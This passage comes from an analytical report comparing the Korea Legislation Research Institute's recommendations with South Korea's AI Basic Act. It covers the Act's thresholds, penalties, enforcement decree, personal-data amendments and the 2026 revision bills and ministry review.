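Park writes that no Korean model had reached the threshold by early 2026, and cites estimates of 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4. Park also argues that training computation has become a poorer guide to what a system can do, because newer systems gain much of their ability from the computation they use while answering. A system trained below the threshold might then be as capable as one above it but not be covered by Article 32.

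Among KLRI's researchers, Ra Ki-won came closest to addressing this subject in the August 2024 proposals on AI safety bodies, but is not known to have proposed a computation threshold or duties for developers. Article 32 also somewhat resembles the rules that survey respondents preferred in 2018, which would vary with how advanced AI is, although Jang advised legislating for the limited AI of the time.

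### Promotion and institutions

Fourteen of the Act's original articles (13 to 26) promote AI technology and industry, while six (31 to 36) contain the main duties of businesses. The government can fund research, support technical standards, help small companies and start-ups, train specialists, and designate AI clusters. Under Article 15, MSIT supports the production and distribution of training data and sets up a system for providing it to the private sector. Article 25 allows administrative and financial support for data centres. Articles 17-2, 22-2 and 22-3, on the costs of using AI products and on research institutes, were added later.

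Jang also wanted the state to support the industry while setting standards for how people use AI. The Act does both, but this match is too general to suggest influence. The Act addresses some of AI's social and economic effects, but most of its detailed provisions promote industry, which Jang had found better developed in Korean law. Counting articles is a crude measure of the Act's emphasis, because many of the promotion articles allow the government to act but don't require it to.

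MSIT draws up a national AI plan every three years under Article 6. Article 7 establishes the National AI Committee, which the current text calls the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, to deliberate on major policies. Article 11 provides for an AI policy centre, and Article 12 for a safety institute that studies risks and ways to protect the public. The Act only partly matches Ra's proposals, because it gives no single body central responsibility for safety.

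Articles 27 and 28 of the Act provide for ethics principles and private ethics committees. Jang had recommended a charter and interim guidelines, whereas the Act makes ethics principles a permanent feature alongside the legal duties. The idea of a charter predates KLRI's study, since the 2017 framework bill already contained one.

### Scope and penalties

The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. Article 36 requires a foreign operator with no address or office in Korea to appoint a representative there if it passes any of several thresholds, such as total annual revenue of 1 trillion won or an average of one million Korean users in the last quarter of the year. Article 4 excludes AI used solely for national defence or security, as specified by decree. As worded, this exclusion should not cover a system that both the police and the army use. No KLRI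 recommendation on the exclusion is known.

Article 40 allows MSIT to inspect businesses and demand records when it suspects a violation, and to order them to correct or stop it. The maximum fine under Article 43 is 30 million won, or about 20,000 US dollars. FPF's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* lists three grounds for a fine: disobeying an order, failing to give the required notice about high-impact or generative AI, and failing to appoint a domestic representative. A company with no risk management plan would therefore receive an order first, and a fine only if it ignored the order. MSIT has suspended most fines for at least the first year. Even after that, the maximum fine is too small to deter a large company by itself, so an order to suspend a service is probably the more serious threat.

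The KLRI is not known to have made any recommendation on the size of fines. As Jang advised, the Act introduces no strict liability for damage caused by AI, though Jang meant only to postpone it.

### Points of agreement and difference

The table compares KLRI's recommendations with the Act. A match means only that the content is similar.

| Subject | KLRI's recommendation | The Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
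| Form of the law | Amend existing statutes (Jang, 2018) | New framework act | Differs |
| Test and fields for high-impact AI | None known | Articles 2 and 33 | No comparison |
| Human control and user protection | Include both (Jang, 2018) | Article 34 | Matches |
| Impact assessment | Permanent assessment of AI and its laws (Jang, 2018) | Suppliers try to assess their own products, Article 35 | Partly matches |
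| Automated decisions by the state | Procedural rules for public bodies (Lee Yoo-bong, October 2024) | A listed field, but duties fall on operators | Partly matches |
| Labelling of AI output | None known | Article 31 | No comparison |
| Personal data and copyright in generative AI | Amend two other statutes (public-law study) | No specific rules | Published after the vote |
| Cybersecurity | Single legal framework (public-law study) | No separate article | Published after the vote |
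| AI safety bodies | Central organisation and research institutions (Ra, August 2024) | Safety institute, Article 12, with powers divided among bodies | Partly matches |
| Computation threshold | None known | Article 32 and the decree | No comparison |
| Industrial promotion | Support industry and set standards for use (Jang, 2018) | Articles 13 to 26, with duties in Articles 31 to 36 | Matches in general aim |
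| Ethics | Charter and guidelines (Jang, 2018) | Articles 27 and 28 | Matches |
| Liability for damage | Postpone strict liability (Jang, 2018) | No strict liability | Matches |
| Defence exclusion and fines | None known | Articles 4 and 43 | No comparison |

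## Application and revision of the Act, 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, five months before the Act took effect, the head of KLRI's AI law unit told a Taiwanese technology newspaper that it looked too broad. The researcher said AI was developing so fast that the Act had come to include many things that are hard to define. Chiang and Chan do not name the researcher in *Lessons from South Korea as Taiwan prepares AI basic law*. Jeong Won-jun, who led the AI Legislation Team that spring, is the most likely source, but no document confirms this.

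The researcher also thought that the Act's place in the legal system was unsettled, because no one had yet decided how much a framework act should regulate, which matters it should leave to other laws, and how it should connect with them. Chiang and Chan then give two recommendations that are apparently also the researcher's. The law should define clearly whom it regulates, but could leave the extent of their duties somewhat open for flexibility. Very detailed controls in decrees or guidelines could amount to overregulation.

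Jeong had defended modest regulation at a civil law conference in April. According to KLRI (2025), Jeong argued that people often cannot trace how an AI system reaches its results, so unless the law sets minimal rules for development, systems may become harder to control once they are in use. This is broadly consistent with the August criticism, although it is unclear who made that criticism.

### The enforcement decree and the grace period

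MSIT released a draft enforcement decree on 8 September 2025 and drafts of two public notices and five guidelines on 17 September (BKL, *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines*, 2025). The formal comment period ran from 12 November to 22 December (Asia Business Daily, *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*). Companies therefore had a month after consultation ended before their duties began. The ministry then allowed a grace period of at least a year for fines.

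The decree narrowed the Act in several places, for instance by exempting some medical products and adding conditions to the computation threshold for high-performance AI, and it did not bring the overregulation that the KLRI researcher feared. It did less to clarify who has which duties, and the ministry left that mainly to its non-binding guidelines. This was nearly the opposite of the August advice, which called for firm definitions of the regulated parties and more flexibility in their duties.

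Industry complained about the same gap. CCIA (2025), an American association of technology companies, told MSIT that the Act and the draft decree used "AI business operator" too broadly and inconsistently. It wanted separate duties for developers and for businesses that build AI into their own services, and a definition of "user" limited to the product's final recipient. A lawyer whom Chiang and Chan interviewed expected contract disputes, because the Act does not settle whether the developer or its business customer must give users advance notice. A professor at Hanyang University was more worried that duties would accumulate. Those for each of the Act's three categories (high-impact, high-performance and generative AI) are fairly light, but they overlap when a system belongs to two or three categories. ITIF went further and argued that computation thresholds, labels and the high-impact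 designation would produce paperwork without making companies more accountable.

The main reply to industry is that a company that breaches the Act by mistake risks little, because the maximum fine is low and fines are suspended during the grace period. But companies still need to know what to put in their contracts, and some of the promised detail is late. According to the Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026), MSIT gave notice of its rules on high-impact duties in March 2026 and of its rules on the safety of high-performance AI in July, and had finalised neither by 29 October. The companies have the better case on the lack of detail. Their claim that the burden is heavy is harder to judge before MSIT has enforced the duties with fines.

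Civic groups had nearly the opposite worry. Chang and colleagues had already objected to the Act's weak penalties, and the grace period weakens enforcement further. The counterargument is that the duties have applied since January 2026 and the ministry can still investigate and issue orders. Yang describes the Act as combining the European emphasis on basic rights with the American emphasis on industry, but leaning towards industry. That seems fairer than saying there is no regulation. Still, the duties do little to help a job applicant rejected by hiring software if nobody enforces them.

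The two complaints are compatible, because a law can be unclear to companies that try to comply and also weak against those that do not. Clearer definitions would help with both problems.

### Personal data in AI development

KLRI's *Legal Frameworks for Enhancing the Lawfulness of Personal Data Processing in AI Development*, a 241-page study dated 31 December 2025, covers one part of the relation between the Act and other laws. It starts from developers' complaint that they cannot tell when they may train AI on personal data without consent. The Personal Information Protection Commission, the data protection regulator, had answered part of the question in July 2024. Its guidance allows developers to use publicly available personal data if their legitimate interests clearly outweigh the rights of the people concerned. A company that wants to train a model on data its customers gave for another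 purpose still needs separate consent or some other legal basis.

KLRI's researchers found three problems where the AI Basic Act meets the Personal Information Protection Act:

- A company that trains generative AI on personal data must have a lawful basis under the data law and meet transparency requirements under the AI law, and these could conflict.
- The data law covers only personal data, whereas the AI Basic Act also extends to industrial and other non-personal data.
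- The regulators for AI and for personal data could compete for jurisdiction and supervisory powers.

They recommended joint guidelines, cooperation between the regulators, and an express rule that the Personal Information Protection Act applies first in matters involving personal data. The EU set a precedent by leaving its data protection law in force under its AI Act. With an express rule, companies would know which requirements to follow if the two Korean statutes conflicted. The rule would not settle which regulator should investigate hiring software that misused applicants' data and lacked human oversight, so the proposal for joint supervision is equally important.

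The researchers then turned to bills already before the Assembly, including those of the legislators Min Byung-deok and Koh Dong-jin. Both would let developers use original personal data, meaning data that nobody has anonymised or pseudonymised, for a purpose other than the one for which they collected it. The person concerned would not have to consent again. KLRI sets out the conditions as follows:

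1. Anonymous or pseudonymous data would make it difficult to develop the technology.
2. The developer has strengthened safeguards, such as a controlled space with technical, managerial and physical protections.
3. The purpose is to promote a public or social interest, and there is very little risk of unfairly harming the people concerned or third parties.
4. The Personal Information Protection Commission has reviewed the case and approved it in advance, with further conditions if necessary.

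Koh's bill would also allow a shorter review if the Commission had already decided a similar case.

KLRI's researchers supported the idea but had many doubts. Korean law already permits the use of pseudonymous data, so a second route for original data might be unnecessary, and a broad exception for AI could make the general rules ineffective. The Commission might find it hard to define a social interest. Others feared instead that requiring a social interest would make the exception almost useless to business. The researchers thought a commercial project could still qualify if it had wider social benefits. They also warned that most organisations would find it very difficult to prove the first condition, and that the Commission would need more staff to review applications and supervise developers afterwards.

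Their foreign comparisons help explain the support. The EU AI Act lets developers reuse personal data inside a regulatory sandbox, a controlled trial supervised by a regulator, but the researchers considered this exception too narrow for general-purpose AI. They thought Korea could learn more from Singapore, which allows companies to use personal data without consent to improve their business or do research if anonymous or pseudonymous data would not be enough.

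The study also shows a change of emphasis at KLRI. A year earlier, the institute's public-law study had proposed bringing operators of generative AI more firmly under the data law. In this study, its researchers described personal data partly as an asset of the community and called rules centred on prior consent too rigid. The two positions are compatible, because a company may have more duties as a processor and also a wider legal basis for training. But the later study is much closer to what developers had been asking for.

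On 20 August 2026 the Assembly amended the Personal Information Protection Act along these lines. According to *AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야*, a column by Hwawoo patent attorney Kwon Eun-gu (2026), developers may use lawfully collected personal data if pseudonymous and anonymous data are not enough, there is a public interest and social need, the developers adopt stronger safeguards, and the Commission approves. The amendment takes effect six months after promulgation.

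Until then, developers who need original recordings have had to work within sandboxes. Kwon cites a system for treating severe trauma, which MSIT admitted on 6 May 2026. It collects video in a resuscitation room where many patients are unconscious, so the hospital asks for consent afterwards and removes identifying details. The ministry also allowed makers of delivery robots to use original video to improve safety. Kwon points out that the patients and pedestrians never applied to take part in an experiment. The same objection applies to the new general rule, under which the Commission's approval replaces the consent of people who may not know that a developer is using their data.

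The conditions in the amendment closely match those KLRI analysed, including the one its researchers thought most organisations could not meet. This is weak evidence that KLRI influenced the amendment, because it was describing bills that legislators had already tabled. Choi Kyung-jin had asked for something similar even earlier, at the September 2024 hearing. Kwon does not mention a rule of precedence between the two statutes, the more distinctive part of KLRI's advice.

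### The 2026 amendments and the new bills

The Assembly passed a set of amendments to the AI Basic Act on 30 December 2025, before the Act was in force. According to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), the changes that needed no further rules, such as the reorganisation of the national AI committee, applied from 22 January 2026. The rest followed on 21 July with an amended decree.

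Nearly all the July changes promote the use of AI. Public bodies must give AI products priority consideration when they buy goods and services. Under the draft decree, a product would qualify if the Korean AI promotion association confirmed that it used AI, or if MSIT listed it. The state can help cover the cost of AI for people who have trouble using it, and the draft included disabled and older people, job seekers, farmers and employees of small companies outside the Seoul area in this group. The draft also set out how universities and companies could found AI research institutes and how ministries could use a state venture fund to support start-ups. None of this addressed the August 2025 criticism, and Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) reported continued industry concern about the criteria for high-impact AI.

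Legislators had meanwhile started on the duties. Between 22 June and 3 August they introduced nine bills to amend the Act, which Ahn Se-jun (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*, surveys. These are the main proposals:

| Sponsor | Subject | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Kim Hyun, Democratic Party | AI agents | Operators set the limits of an agent's authority in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems |
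| Lee Hoon-ki, Democratic Party | Training data | The Act states that developers may use non-personal data for training |
| Kim Woo-young, Democratic Party | Labelling | No label for simple editing help, such as colour correction |
| Ahn Cheol-soo, People Power Party | Labelling | Developers add machine-readable marks, and service providers add marks that users can recognise |
| Chae Hyun-il, Democratic Party | Public sector security | Public bodies review security before using AI and control its access to their systems |
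| Kim Sung-won, People Power Party | Dangerous models | The state designates and manages models that threaten national security or public safety |
| Jeon Jong-deok, Progressive Party | Employment | High-impact AI includes systems that strongly influence job placement, the assignment of tasks and personnel management |

The bill on agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software) addresses a technology that the 2024 text does not name. The Act already lists hiring, and Jeon's bill would extend protection to the treatment of people at work. Ahn Cheol-soo's bill would add to the Act the kind of division between developers and service providers that CCIA wanted, but only for labels. The two security bills would add duties to the AI Basic Act, whereas KLRI's public-law study had recommended a single legal framework for cybersecurity.

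A separate bill, introduced in September 2026, is closer to an earlier KLRI proposal. In October 2024, Lee Yoo-bong of KLRI had called for rules on the state's own use of AI. Democrat Cha Ji-ho and eleven other legislators proposed the bill, which would give people a right to use public AI services without discrimination and to request an explanation or review of AI decisions (Kim Mi-jeong, 2026, *국회, 'AI기본사회법' 발의*). Nothing shows that Cha relied on Lee's proposal, and civic groups and the human rights commission had pressed for similar protections.

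### The review by MSIT

The ministry began its own review in March 2026. Jenny Lee (2026), in *South Korea opens formal review channel for AI Basic Act changes*, describes it as a formal forum for industry, academia and civil society. The review took the form of a 50-person research group with three sections, covering scholarship and the legal system, industry, and civil society. Each section discusses the Act separately, and all three try to reconcile their views in a plenary meeting.

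Lee Na-yeon (2026) reports in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수* that a smaller group began turning the results into draft clauses in September. The group includes leading members of the three sections because the organisers thought written minutes would not convey what people had meant. It is also considering agents, robots and other physical AI, and the bills already before the Assembly. It may draft two or more versions of a clause where the sections disagree sharply. MSIT planned to pursue the changes in the fourth quarter, after consulting other public bodies.

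The National Information Society Agency, which MSIT assigned to draft the original bill, according to Park, runs the drafting group. It also hosted the opening of the AI Policy Center on 30 June. ETNews's *인공지능정책센터 출범* (2026) describes the center as a body to help make policy and revise AI laws. KISDI, another state institute, did the practical work on a new set of national AI ethics principles. MSIT has thus continued to rely on institutions it already works with.

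KLRI has no known role in either group, but Lee Na-yeon does not name the members, so a KLRI researcher could be among them. KLRI hoped that its December 2025 study would serve as a reference for decrees, guidelines and later amendments, but no known document from the review cites it. KLRI's only documented connection with the 2026 text is that its English translation site carries the amended Act.

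Large companies sent the ministry their own list. On 29 October the Federation of Korean Industries, their main association, announced 19 requests, which the Busan Ilbo summarises. The first concerned AI that a company builds for internal work and shares with its affiliates. Each affiliate is a separate legal person, so the company may count as a supplier, and the federation wanted such systems exempt unless they were high-impact. It also asked the government to:

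- make a business responsible for managing the risks if it turns a general office tool into a high-impact service
- replace public disclosure of the measures taken for high-impact AI with a duty on developers to give the information to the businesses they supply
- limit generative AI to systems meant to produce content such as text, pictures and video, since the present definition might include software that only calculates a score
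- state whether AI that searches for new drugs or predicts toxicity falls outside the high-impact duties

Several of these requests would make the Act clearer, and the first would place responsibility with the party best able to carry it. The second would tell businesses that buy AI more about it, but leave patients, applicants and journalists with less information. The federation also wanted more official detail on specific cases, including the two overdue notices, whereas the KLRI researcher had warned in 2025 against too much such detail.

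### The November principles

Legislators and the government had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI by 19 October 2026, 29 months into the Assembly's term, compared with 170 in the whole of the previous four-year term. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선* (Kim Dong-won, 2026) reports that the national AI committee gave this increase as the reason for the "AI legislation framework" it adopted on 6 November. Under the framework, if the AI Basic Act or another statute can deal with a problem, ministries should amend that statute or its decrees before proposing a new one. They should also prefer clarifying existing standards for businesses to adding duties.

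The committee made exceptions. Defence and national security fall outside the Act, so the government will first consider a separate law for them. Data centres may also get their own law if speed matters for competitiveness. If misuse of AI creates a real danger to life, physical safety or basic rights that existing law cannot handle, the government will seek new legislation quickly. Ministries are to check their bills against the framework, and the committee will monitor whether they do. Members of the Assembly can still introduce any bill.

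The Seoul Shinmun's *AI 입법 중복 막는다* (2026) describes the purpose as preventing overlap and conflict between AI laws, which was also the KLRI researcher's concern in August 2025. The preference for amending existing laws resembles Jang's 2018 advice, but Jang wanted amendments so that the country would not need a framework act for AI, while the committee has made such an act the centre of the system. The government had also favoured sectoral amendments in its 2020 roadmap, and anyone dealing with 477 bills might prefer amendment without having read KLRI's work. No known source credits the institute with the principles.
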